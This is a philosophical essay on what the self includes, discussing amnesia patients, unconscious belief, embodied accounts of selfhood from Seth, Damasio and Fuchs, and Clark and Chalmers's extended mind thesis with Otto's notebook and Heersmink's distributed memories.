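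Frankfurt could accept much of this if his question is which desires speak for a person, since a desire can fail to do so and still be hers. Jo's prejudice is likewise hers. *Am I A Racist?* considers people like her under the three main accounts of racism, which define it by belief, behaviour or feeling, and concludes that none of them justifies calling such people racists. That may be correct, but Jo would still have a prejudice. The word "racist" describes a person's character, and a prejudice can be part of her mind even if it is a small part that does not represent the whole. Disowning a state therefore does not put it outside the self.

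The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds the more radical view that no belief is ever conscious. He argues that what we call conscious thoughts are sensory images, mostly of ourselves speaking, and that we find out what we believe by quickly and fallibly interpreting our own words and behaviour. If he is right, Jo's tolerant opinions, assuming she really holds them, are as unconscious as her prejudice, and a self confined to consciousness would contain no beliefs. Many philosophers reject his view, but it shows how much we assume about what is conscious when we confine the self to consciousness.

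### What amnesia leaves behind

Amnesia is a test of how much of a person depends on conscious recollection. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, set out the usual divisions of long-term memory. *Episodic* memory is of events as the person experienced them at a particular time and place. *Semantic* memory is of facts, including facts about oneself such as one's date of birth. *Procedural* memory consists of skills, such as riding a bicycle.

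The most famous amnesic patient, H.M., had surgery for epilepsy that removed a large part of his medial temporal lobes, on the inner sides of the brain. Afterwards he could form no new episodic memories, and he did not know whether his parents were alive. He still enjoyed telling stories about the guns he had owned as a boy, and he took himself to be that boy. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that she had asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing it and his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first. Over three days he became good at it, although each day he did not remember trying it before.

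People with amnesia can acquire preferences in the same way. In 1985 the psychologist Marcia Johnson and two colleagues studied patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows heavy drinking. The patients saw photographs of two men and heard life stories that portrayed one as good and the other as bad. About three weeks later most preferred the good man, though they could recall almost nothing they had heard about him.

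Some amnesic patients have even known how their personalities had changed without recalling the period in which they changed. After a motorcycle accident that also altered his personality, K.C., a Canadian, could not recall a single event of his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to describe his character, his description agreed with his mother's account of what he was like after the accident. Klein and others studied W.J., a student who hit her head in her first year at university and temporarily lost her memory of the preceding months. They asked her to rate her traits as they had been at university, first while she had amnesia and again once she had recovered. Her answers barely changed, and they fitted the person she had become at university better than the person she had been at school.

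D.B., who was 79, had lost more than any of these patients. After his heart stopped and his brain went without oxygen, he could not remember anything he had ever done, and according to Klein and Nichols he was unaware that he had a past. But he could describe his own character, and his descriptions were consistent across sessions and agreed with his daughter's.

On a theory that a person consists of their recollections, almost nothing of D.B. was left. On the whole-mind view a great deal was left, including his character and his knowledge of it, which is surely closer to what his daughter would have said. These cases don't refute animalism, since D.B. was also the same living animal throughout. Nor do they show that character is entirely unconscious, because D.B. could say what he was like when asked, though he could not recall any of the experience from which he had learned it.

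### The patient who did not own his memories

R.B. had the opposite problem. He was an engineer in his forties when a car hit him as he was cycling. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will and in detail, and those that Klein and Nichols could check with other people were accurate. But they didn't feel like his. He said that remembering a childhood day at the beach was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He could picture himself studying with friends at MIT, and he accepted that he had a degree from there, but the scenes seemed to have happened to somebody else. His memories from after the accident felt normal, and so did his character. When Klein asked about his traits, he said he definitely had "no identity problem".

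R.B.'s feeling that his memories were his own came back piecemeal. One memory would suddenly feel like his while a related one still seemed foreign, and he could find no pattern in the order. After about eight months, they all felt like his.

Klein and Nichols think that one process in the brain supplies the content of a memory and another supplies the sense that it is one's own. This bears on an old objection to Locke, that defining identity in terms of memory seems to assume what it is meant to explain, because people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit answered by defining *quasi-memory*, which is like memory except that the experience need not have been one's own. Somebody must have had the experience, and it must have caused the apparent memory in the right way. Schechtman objected that the sense that a memory is one's own cannot be separated from its content. Klein and Nichols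 cite R.B. as evidence that it can, as does the philosopher Sven Bernecker in *Further thoughts on memory* (2011).

Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, doubts this reading of the case. R.B. said that his recollections felt like imagining, and he compared them with what he knew about the Civil War. Roache infers that they may not have felt like memories at all, in which case he wasn't having ordinary memories that lacked one feature. Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replies that an extraordinary number of imaginings would then have had to turn into memories within a few months. But Roache claims only that R.B.'s memories *felt* like imaginings, and that feeling could have faded as he recovered. Klein has better evidence in R.B.'s further testimony that remembering was like watching a film about himself that he hadn't made.

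It may be impossible to settle what R.B.'s experience was like. He is one patient describing something that is hard to put into words, and The Brains Blog's *The experience of ownership in memory* (2019) counts his as the one relatively clear case of its kind. The disagreement matters little to the whole-mind view, however, because both sides accept that the memories were R.B.'s. They were accurate, and his own experiences had caused them. If the self included only what feels like one's own, his childhood memories would have stopped being part of him when the car hit him and become part of him again one scene at a time over eight months. It is much easier to believe that the memories were his all along and that he had lost the feeling that they were.

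### Beliefs, breathing and the lost name

If a state can belong to someone without her being aware of it, endorsing it or feeling that it is hers, it is unclear what doesn't belong to her. For example, cells in her brain stem set the rhythm of her breathing, and other cells speed it up when carbon dioxide makes her blood more acidic. Few people would say that this process is part of who they are in the way that their beliefs are.

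Some definitions of the unconscious self make no distinction here. Schaefer and Northoff (2017), in *Who Am I*, propose that the self has an unconscious part, based at least partly in the brain areas that deal with touch and movement. They call a process unconscious when thinking about oneself usually reveals nothing about it, and the control of breathing meets that description easily. (Part of their evidence is also shaky. They cite an experiment in which people who had washed their hands judged wrongdoing less harshly, but other researchers who repeated it with many more people did not find the effect.)

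The obvious remedy is to include only states that have content, but this rule alone does not easily exclude the control of breathing. A belief is about something and can be true or false, and a desire can be satisfied or frustrated. The woman's belief that Paris is in France has content, while the muscles that move her ribs do not. But the cells that respond to acid arguably carry information about carbon dioxide, and they can respond wrongly, so they have content in a minimal sense.

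In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich suggested a way to tell beliefs from the information that other systems in the brain use. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one. If a woman believes that Paris is in France and learns that her brother is in Paris, she will conclude that he is in France. Whatever information her breathing system has about carbon dioxide speeds up her breathing but does not combine with her beliefs in this way. Stich's second criterion was that people can usually become conscious of their beliefs. A defender of the whole-mind view cannot require this without bringing back the boundary between conscious and unconscious that she set out to remove.

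The remaining test is one of integration, rather like the test Arpaly and Schroeder apply to motives, and integration comes in degrees. Jo's prejudice is a borderline case. If it combines with her other beliefs and her desire for a reliable shop assistant, so that she passes over a black applicant, it is working as a belief does. If it only makes her slower at sorting words, it is closer to a reflex. The test also leaves room for things outside the head, since the entries in a notebook that someone constantly consults may be well integrated with her other thoughts.

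Memory retrieval is hard to classify as content or machinery. When someone recalls a colleague's name, the name is content, but the search that found it is neither true nor false, which makes it look like machinery. Unlike breathing, however, remembering also draws on a person's beliefs. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, gives the example of recalling that a colleague was at a meeting when she was in fact away that day. The mistake happens because the colleague nearly always comes, and the person remembering relies on that belief about her. Rugg and Renoult (2025) likewise note that what someone retrieves about an event may only partly determine the content of the memory, with general knowledge and the present situation supplying the rest.

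It may therefore be a mistake to classify retrieval as a whole. The chemistry by which one nerve cell excites another is much the same in everybody, so there is little reason to call it part of this woman in particular. But the path from a picture of an office door to a certain name depends on what she has learned and whom she has met, and it is as much her own as the name is.

The store of names and the means of finding them may be impossible to separate in practice. H.M. kept his childhood stories after losing the tissue he needed to form new memories, so some of the machinery of memory can go while old content stays. But on one common model, which Bernecker cautiously accepts, a memory consists in the strengths of many connections between nerve cells, the same connections hold many memories, and remembering is activity spreading through them. If the woman's memory works this way, the store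 and the means of finding names are largely the same tissue, so a surgeon could not remove one and leave the other.

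## The view that the living body is part of the self

If a surgeon could not separate a woman's memories from the means of retrieving them, perhaps nobody could separate her brain from the rest of her body either. Her heart keeps her brain alive, her brain speeds up and slows her heart, and each adjusts to the other from second to second. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that the boundary of the self is that of the whole living body.

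Arguments for this view often mix claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the body shapes the mind, which is hard to dispute given the effects of hunger and alcohol. A stronger claim is that nothing could have a mind like ours without some kind of body. The strongest is that a person's own body, with its particular heart, gut and skin, is part of her. According to *Evolving Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, supporters of embodied cognitive science hold both that the body affects thinking and that it is a proper part of the system that thinks. Evidence for the first claim is easy to find, but it does not establish the second, since coffee also affects thinking without being part of the system that thinks.

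### How a body shapes a mind

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, strongly influenced the modern discussion. They argued that perceiving means actively exploring the world rather than passively receiving a picture of it, so what a creature perceives depends on what its body can do. One of their examples was an experiment from the 1960s by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while harnessed in pairs. One kitten walked and pulled the other along in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. When released some weeks later, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, but those that had ridden bumped into things and fell over edges as if blind.

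Varela, Thompson and Rosch called their approach enactive. As *Making sense of sense making* (2012) explains it, living things actively maintain themselves, and in doing so they bring about a world in which some things matter to them. Sugar, for example, is food only because some organisms need it.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999) that people understand abstract things through bodily experience. They thought that phrases such as "a warm welcome" and "rising prices" reflect how we think. On their account, we connect affection with warmth because we felt warm when someone held us as babies, and quantity with height because we saw the level in a glass rise as someone poured in water. A creature that nobody had ever held, and that had grown up without gravity, might have quite different ideas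 of affection and quantity.

All of this could be true even if the mind were entirely in the head. The imaging studies that *Who Am I* cites in support of Lakoff and Johnson link such metaphors to brain areas that process touch. Andy Clark is best known for arguing that a notebook can be part of someone's mind, but in *Spreading the Joy?* (2009) he thinks that the machinery of consciousness is probably all in the brain and nervous system. One of his examples is a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues developed for blind people, in which a camera on the person's head drives a grid of small stimulators on the back or tongue. At first people feel only touches. If they move the camera themselves, they gradually begin to have something more like sight, and they duck when a ball comes towards them.

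The philosopher Alva Noë takes such results to show that brain, body and world together produce visual experience. Clark replies that moving about may only train the brain, which could then produce the experience on its own. Walking may likewise have taught the kittens to see without being part of their seeing.

### How regulating a body could feel like being someone

Some neuroscientists, of whom Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth are the best known, make the bolder proposal that the feeling of being anyone at all comes from the brain's regulation of its body. Seth's *We Are Beast Machines* (Nautilus, 2021), written for general readers, starts from the fact that the brain has no direct access to the heart or the blood. It has to infer the causes of the signals that nerves and chemicals bring it.

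He thinks it does this by prediction. Suppose a woman has skipped dinner. Her brain is already predicting the signals that would arrive if her blood sugar were normal, and the actual signals don't match. Neuroscientists call the mismatch a prediction error. With the outside world, the brain usually removes such an error by changing its guess, as when what looked like a cat in the road turns out to be a paper bag. If it did that with blood sugar, it would estimate the low level accurately but do nothing to raise it, and she could die. So it keeps the prediction as a target, like the setting on a thermostat, and changes the body until the signals match. Her liver releases stored sugar, and she goes to find something to eat.

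Her brain treats temperature in the same way, and when the signals are too low, she shivers and puts on her coat. But the targets for heartbeat and blood pressure have to change, for instance when she stands up. Physiologists call this allostasis, which means keeping the body stable by changing it, often before the need arises. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) proposes that the automatic reflexes that regulate the body follow such predictions from higher up in the brain. *Integrative Model for Interoception and Exteroception* (2025) adds that the brain weights each prediction error by its estimate of the signal's reliability. This may explain why some people notice every flutter of their heart and others notice almost none.

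To account for feelings, Seth next proposes that what people consciously perceive is the brain's best guess, and that the character of an experience depends on what the guess is for. When a woman looks at a coffee cup, the guess is for finding out what is there, and she sees a solid object with a far side. A fielder running to catch a cricket ball uses perception to control his movement. He keeps moving so that the angle at which he looks up at the ball increases more and more slowly, which brings him to the right place without his working out where the ball will land. Seth thinks the fielder experiences something like how catchable the ball is. Predictions about the body are also for control, so the woman experiences them as things going well or badly, in the form of hunger, dread or relief.

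According to Seth, the brain constantly predicts the condition of the whole body at a level beneath the emotions, and a person experiences this prediction as a shapeless sense of simply being alive. He thinks all other experience of being a self rests on this. In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) argue that the self doesn't seem like an object because the predictions behind it serve to regulate the body, not to find out what is there. They argue that it seems to stay the same because the brain keeps temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits throughout a person's life.

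Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, also hold that bodily feelings are the basis of an uninterrupted sense of self. They emphasise the structure of the nerves involved. Most nerve fibres that serve sight, movement and language are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals and keeps out interference. But in mammals about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain stem to the heart, lungs and gut, have no myelin, and the rest have little. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore affect them along their whole length. A few parts of the brain also lack the barrier that normally separates the brain from the blood, and one of these can detect poison in the blood and trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio conclude that in interoception the signals of body and nerve "comingle".

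These theories fit together well, but the direct evidence for them is thin. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) suggests only that a lasting sense of self "may emerge" from the brain's modelling of bodily states. A 2025 review, *Bodily Self-Disturbances and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia*, cites experiments in which people became better at sensing their internal signals after looking at their own faces, and a finding that people who sense these signals well treat a smaller region of space around them as their own. These results show that interoception, the sensing of the body's internal signals, is related to the sense of self, but not that it produces it. Another 2025 review, *Minding the moving self*, stresses that interoception works together with sight, touch, balance and movement, which makes its own contribution hard to isolate.

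The theories also do not explain why predictions of this kind should feel like anything. A thermostat acts to reach a target temperature but presumably doesn't feel cold. Seth answers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that living matter is special. A cell constantly rebuilds its own material and maintains its own boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis, and neurons may fire partly to clear out harmful chemicals. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth relies on might not be unique to living things.

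Even if Seth is right, his account does not show that the woman's heart is part of her. Clark points out that a thought about a distant beach is not itself on the beach. Likewise, the predictions Seth describes are about her heart, but her brain makes them. He describes a mind that needs a body to regulate. Singer and Damasio come closer to making the body part of the machinery of the mind, because on their account there is no clear boundary between nerves and the rest of the body. But an unclear boundary between a nerve fibre and the tissue around it does not make the whole liver part of that machinery.

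### Habit and the body's past

Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, argues that a person's continuity over time depends on the body. *Self across time* (Fuchs, 2016) describes two sides of bodily existence. From the outside, it is the life of an organism, which keeps its form while constantly replacing its matter. From the inside, it is a background feeling of being alive, which comes before any memory. When travelling, Fuchs sometimes wakes up without knowing where he is, or for a moment even who he is, but he never has to work out that he is the one waking up. He thinks the life of the organism and the feeling of being alive are two aspects of a single process, and that we need both to persist as self-aware beings.

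This gives Fuchs an answer to the problem of dreamless sleep, which Dainton solved by appealing to an unbroken capacity for consciousness. Fuchs denies that sleep ever interrupts experience completely. Sleepers pull up the blankets when they are cold, some people can wake at a time they chose beforehand, and researchers have found dreams in every phase of sleep. He concludes that there is a continuous scale from deep sleep to full alertness. The evidence for the scale is good, but it doesn't show that any experience remains in the deepest sleep. A sleeper could pull up a blanket by reflex, or through unconscious processes like those that control breathing.

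Fuchs's argument about habit is stronger. He can type with ten fingers but could not describe where the letters are. The Israeli writer Aharon Appelfeld, who survived the Second World War as a child hiding in Ukrainian forests, forgot many names and places from that time, but for years after the war he still walked quickly and close to the walls, as if slipping away from someone. One of Fuchs's patients, a man of 78 with advanced dementia, hardly recognized his relatives and could barely move about on his own. When his grandsons played football outside, he got up, dribbled the ball, showed them tricks and explained them, and for half an hour the illness hardly showed. Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost almost all his memories to a brain infection and feels every half minute or so that he has only just woken up, but he could still conduct his old choir in his own style.

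Fuchs calls what these people kept "body memory", and he is surely right that it is part of who they are. But the name is misleading because, by his own account, such skills depend on the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and other structures deep in the brain, which dementia and amnesia often spare. The whole-mind view therefore already covers these cases, as it covers H.M.'s skill at mirror drawing. In MIND Foundation's *Did consciousness arise to keep the body alive?*, Seth was asked about a musician with such a loss. He said that a person's sense of having a life story can wear away while other aspects of selfhood stay more or less intact, though he doubted that any aspect is completely separable from the rest.

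The footballer's legs do matter to his skill, though, because he learned to move those particular legs. Fuchs uses this point to argue that a brain transplant would not preserve the person. A pianist's brain in a new body would have to relearn the piano, and even how to run, because her movements would no longer fit the length and weight of her limbs. Her hormones, gut feelings and facial expressions would no longer match the emotions her brain was used to. She would see a stranger in the mirror and hear a stranger's voice. Fuchs concludes that the operation would create a new and severely disturbed individual, continuous with neither the donor nor the recipient. Animalists such as Olson, by contrast, usually grant that the patient would inherit the donor's psychology.

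The predictions are plausible, and they help correct stories in which the patient sits up and starts talking. But they describe a great qualitative change, which a person can undergo while remaining the same person. Fuchs also discusses a man with schizophrenia who, at 21, began to doubt that his arms were his own and had to watch them closely to make sure. Fuchs thinks this patient has lost something basic to selfhood, but accepts that he is still the same person. A transplant patient who felt just as estranged from her new body might also still be the same person.

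### A vat that turns into a body

Parfit imagined surgeons keeping a conscious cerebrum alive in a vat. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson, one of the writers of *The Embodied Mind*, and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli (2011) treat what such a vat would have to do as an engineering problem. At each step, their design for the vat includes more of what a body has.

A brain in a vat needs protection, a fluid to float in, a way to remove its waste, and a supply of blood or something like it. Blood flow increases wherever a group of neurons becomes more active, so the vat needs a pump and vessels that respond to local demand from moment to moment. It also needs something to top up the oxygen, sugar and many other substances, and to keep each within safe limits.

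This equipment would have to follow the brain's activity, and the brain would have to help regulate the equipment, as it now helps regulate the heart and lungs. The brain is always active, even without stimulation, and its needs depend on what it has just done, so nobody could run the equipment from the outside on a fixed schedule.

A brain in a vat must also receive the right stimulation. When someone looks around a room, the signals in each fibre of the optic nerve change with every eye movement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that no computer could calculate these signals in time, and that storing every possible response in advance would be hopeless too. Thompson and Cosmelli think that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real artificial senses and limbs under its own control. The vat would then be a body in their sense, a system that keeps itself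 going and controls its own interactions with the world, whether or not it is made of flesh.

The sensory step is the least convincing. A dreamer has vivid experiences while most of her muscles are slack and she senses little of her surroundings, so a brain may not need working limbs to be conscious. Thompson and Cosmelli could drop that step and keep the others, because a dreamer's brain still regulates her body.

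Damasio had already argued that anyone who fed a disembodied brain realistic signals would only have built a "body surrogate", and that the signals would be unlikely to match the real ones closely enough to produce a normal mind. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro thought this was confused, because the mind should be normal if the signals match the real ones, and the thought experiment is impossible if they cannot match. Thompson and Cosmelli reply on Damasio's behalf that the same inputs do not guarantee the same brain states, since tiny differences in a brain's own activity can grow into large ones. They add that most of the signals a brain gets from the body are responses to that activity, so nobody could prepare them beforehand.

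Another objection, from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, is that scientists have never found cells outside the brain whose activity matches what someone is experiencing. People stop feeling a part of the body when the brain areas for it are damaged, but they can go on feeling a limb they have lost. Clark adds that conscious experience may depend on neurons firing together to within a thousandth of a second, which may be too fast for the rest of the body to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such findings concern what distinguishes one experience from another, such as seeing a face from seeing a house, in people who are already awake. Whether a creature is conscious at all is a separate question, and depends on deep parts of the brain that are closely involved in regulating the body.

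This reply is fair, but it leaves them with a weaker conclusion than they first seem to draw. They accept, following the philosopher Susan Hurley, that a person's brain states might completely determine her experiences even though nobody could ever detach the brain from a body to check. They have argued only that scientists cannot *explain* consciousness by studying the brain alone. One could agree with that and still think that the conscious thing is the brain.

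### From some body to this one

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows that a conscious brain needs a body, but that body is a new one made by engineers, and the old one may be dead. Parfit could accept nearly all of this, since on his view he goes wherever his cerebrum goes. The argument even slightly supports his view, since it implies that something else can do his old body's job.

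A person might need a body without being partly made of the one they have, so a defender of this view needs another premise. The premise that a mind includes whatever it constantly depends on is too broad, because it would make the air part of the mind. Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, calls this mistake the embodiment fallacy. His own premise is that a mind is present in the whole integrated system that is both necessary and sufficient for a consciousness like ours. He takes this system to consist of all the vital organs, "right out to the skin", and nothing beyond. He argues that consciousness ends if a vital organ fails and nothing replaces it, and that a faulty thyroid or a rush of adrenaline changes what consciousness is like. But a body is not sufficient for consciousness, since without air it would lose consciousness in less than a minute. Unless Hanna can explain why the lungs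 are part of the system and the air in them isn't, he has not justified drawing the boundary at the skin.

The most common objection to counting the body as part of the self is that people can lose much of their body, or the use of it, and remain the same person. After paralysis, an amputation or a heart transplant, they still have the same memories, relationships and obligations. People don't generally think that a heart recipient becomes partly the donor.

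One reply is that something can be a part without being an essential part. A table is still the same table after a carpenter replaces one of its legs, but the old leg was part of it. People also survive the loss of some neurons, and nobody infers from this that neurons are not part of a person. The reply is correct, but it only answers an objection and gives no reason to believe that the living body is part of the self.

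Hanna replies that an organ's function counts, not the particular matter it is made of, so an artificial heart that does the same work takes the old heart's place in the system. This handles transplants and prosthetics well, but not the case of an amputee who has no prosthesis, since Hanna holds that losing a limb without an equivalent replacement would "modify or lose your mind". If he means that she can no longer do certain things, the claim is uncontroversial. If he means that there is now less of her mind, Descartes's answer that cutting off a foot takes nothing away from the mind still seems better.

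Thompson and Cosmelli can answer that paralysis and amputation leave the regulation of the body mostly in place, which is what matters to their view. A heart transplant is a harder test, because surgeons cut the heart's nerves and the patient's brain receives no nerve signals from it for months afterwards. Yet patients do not report losing their sense of self. Damasio and Seth could point out that the lungs, gut and blood vessels still send signals, so much of the regulation continues. If so, no single organ matters much to the sense of self.

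In all these cases the patient keeps her brain and most of her body, so they do not show which of the two she goes with. Replacing everything below the neck at once, as in Parfit's Transplanted Head, would separate them, but defenders of the body disagree about whether she would survive. Hanna should say that she does if the new body has the same powers as the old one. Fuchs thinks that she would not, because the operation breaks the continuity of her life. But her head stays alive throughout, and an organism can survive the gradual replacement of nearly all its matter. Fuchs would have to show that replacing everything below the neck in an afternoon ends a life that replacing it over ten years would not. Animalists also have to explain when one organism ends and another begins, and no discovery about how the brain regulates a heartbeat will settle that question.

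## The view that the self extends into notebooks, devices and other people

Hanna, who draws the boundary of the mind at the skin, also holds that an artificial heart can replace a natural one if it does the same work. But if the work is what counts, it is hard to see why the thing that does it has to be inside the body. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had already raised this difficulty about thinking in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they argued that people do some of their thinking outside their heads, and that a person's beliefs, and even the person, can include things like notebooks. They listed their names "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Chalmers was evidently less convinced.

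### Turning shapes in Tetris

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down a screen and the player turns each one to fit a gap below. She can imagine the shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to help them see whether a shape will fit at all. Kirsh and Maglio called this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make thinking easier, as opposed to one done for its physical result, such as filling a hole in a dam with cement.

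Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would agree that what the implant does is part of her thinking, just as ordinary mental rotation is. But the computer does the same job for the player who presses the button, and the only obvious difference is that it works outside her head. Treating that difference as decisive would simply assume that thinking happens only in the head. Clark and Chalmers therefore propose what philosophers call the parity principle. If something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it went on in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking.

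Clark and Chalmers accept that consciousness doesn't extend into a games console, but they reject the objection that the console therefore can't be part of someone's thinking. Retrieving memories, using language and acquiring skills all depend on processes outside awareness, so a process can be part of someone's thinking without being conscious. If the search that found the lost name for the woman at the party isn't part of her thinking because she wasn't aware of it, the console can be excluded for the same reason. Defenders of the whole-mind view do count that search as part of her thinking, so they need a different reason for excluding things outside the skull.

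A more promising reason to deny that a device can be part of someone's mind is that people always have their brains with them but can walk away from a device. Clark and Chalmers think this objection has some force. But they argue that if someone plugged an extra memory module into her brain for an afternoon, its work would be part of her thinking while it was plugged in. They conclude that she only needs to be able to rely on having the thing when she needs it. Tools outside the body can meet this condition, as slide rules did for engineers who carried them on their belts wherever they went. Brains aren't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

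### Inga and Otto

Clark and Chalmers compare two people in New York to argue that beliefs, as well as cognitive processes, can lie partly outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere so that he can write down what he learns and look it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

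Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the belief was dispositional. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. They count information as a belief because of how it guides what a person does, and the notebook entry guides Otto as the stored memory guides Inga. They reject the alternative, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory.

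Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically just like Otto inside the skin but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake as the museum's address. Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street and will walk there. If that is the right description, two people can differ in what they believe without any difference inside their bodies.

Clark and Chalmers argue that the other differences between Otto and Inga don't matter. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, and she doesn't lose her beliefs then. Otto has to use his eyes to retrieve information, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees its stored information displayed in front of it, and this hardly shows that it has no memories.

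Clark and Chalmers reject the remaining objection, that Otto believes nothing about the museum until he reads the entry and thinks "It's on 53rd Street." By this standard, they answer, Inga had no belief until she remembered, and most of anyone's beliefs would disappear. Their case therefore relies on the unconscious a second time, because it assumes, as we ordinarily do, that people have beliefs they are not thinking about. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* treats the claim about such states as the interesting form of the thesis, because it may expose a tension in how we think about minds or selves.

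### How much could count

If a notebook can hold beliefs, one might worry that anything can. Clark and Chalmers don't give a strict definition, but they list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. He seldom acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether a belief needs the last feature, since people may pick up beliefs from things they never consciously noticed.

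The requirement that a person must have accepted information in the past in order to believe it is difficult to drop. Milojevic (2020), in *Extended mind, functionalism and personal identity*, describes a problem devised by the philosopher Mark Sprevak. Suppose that a Martian stores his memories as ink marks inside his head, and was born with some that he has never examined, including one that records the size of a certain star. He seems to believe what these marks record. A man on Earth owns a book with the same information but has never opened it. By the parity principle, he would seem to believe it as well, which is absurd. Requiring past acceptance avoids this result, but it also implies that the Martian doesn't believe what his unexamined marks record. I think Clark and Chalmers would do better to accept that he lacks these beliefs.

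Clark and Chalmers also allowed that a person's mind could extend into other people. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might work for the other as the notebook does for Otto. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's own favourite dishes.

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would generally fail their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That now describes a great many people. In 2025 Clark applied the idea to generative AI, arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems partly out of tools and that we should judge the technology's promise and threat with this in mind. By the 1998 conditions, AI assistants are a mixed case. A woman may have one on her phone all day and rarely decide anything without it. But she would be unwise to accept its answers automatically,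 because it sometimes makes things up, and she has not accepted most of them before. When the assistant looks up what she told it last spring, it is much like Otto's notebook. When it composes an answer she has never heard, it is more like a well-read friend, whom she would normally ask in order to learn something she doesn't yet believe.

### The step from mind to self

All this is about Otto's mind. Clark and Chalmers turn to Otto himself only in their last few paragraphs, where they ask whether an extended mind implies an extended self and answer "It seems so." With its unstated step filled in, their reasoning is as follows:

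1. A person's dispositional beliefs are part of the person, although she isn't conscious of them.
2. Some of Otto's dispositional beliefs consist partly of entries in his notebook.
3. If something is part of a person, then whatever it consists of is also part of that person.
4. So the entries in Otto's notebook are part of Otto.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the self can extend beyond the body. Their first premise is that the self goes beyond consciousness, which they say most of us already accept. They think that anyone who rejects their conclusion has to reduce the self to whatever states are active at a given moment, and that such a self would have little psychological continuity.

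But the first premise is ambiguous. Clark and Chalmers write that dispositional beliefs are in some deep sense part of who a person is. This is plainly true as an answer to the characterization question, which asks what features define someone. A woman's profession is also part of who she is in that sense, but it doesn't follow that it is one of her parts, as her hand is. The argument needs her beliefs to be parts of her in this stronger sense.

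### Heersmink's distributed self

The philosopher Richard Heersmink has done the most to develop the idea, and he focuses on the kind of self that the characterization question is about. Otto's notebook contains facts such as addresses, whereas Heersmink's *Distributed selves* (2017) concerns people's memories of their own lives. He adopts Schechtman's view that someone makes herself the person she is by understanding her life as an unfolding story. People condense what happens to them, so a man may remember that he saw a film last year but hardly any of its plot. Schechtman compares the raw record to an archive and the story to a biography that the person keeps revising. Heersmink argues that if the story consists of memories, and some of those memories are spread over objects and other people, the self is spread over them as well.

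His example of a memory spread over two people is a conversation that psychologists recorded between a husband and wife who had been married for decades. They were trying to name a musical they had seen on their honeymoon more than forty years before, and neither knew the title when asked alone. The wife remembered that John Hanson had been in it. This prompted the husband to say "Desert Song", which she at once recognized. The couple had the memory, in the sense of being able to produce the title, though neither spouse had it alone.

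Heersmink (2017), in *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects*, extends this to photographs, diaries and keepsakes. One woman told researchers about a mug she had owned for nearly twenty years, which reminded her of working in publishing in London and of buying her first house. Heersmink thinks that whether such an object is part of its owner's memory is a matter of degree, depending on how often the owner uses it, how far they trust it, and whether they could remember the event without it. A box of souvenirs in the attic is rarely used, but its owner may be unable to remember some events without it.

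His best evidence comes from lifelogging, in which people use devices to record their daily lives. The SenseCam is a small camera that hangs round the neck and takes pictures automatically. In 2007 Emma Berry and her colleagues reported that a patient with amnesia remembered recent events better, in both the short and the long term, after looking through SenseCam pictures of them. Catherine Loveday and Martin Conway found that the pictures brought back memories more effectively than written records did. A team led by Masashi Crete-Nishihata made "multimedia biographies" for twelve people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairments. These were videos of 15 to 60 minutes that told the person's life story with photographs, letters, home movies and music. The patients and their families saw the videos as a way of preserving the patient's personhood.

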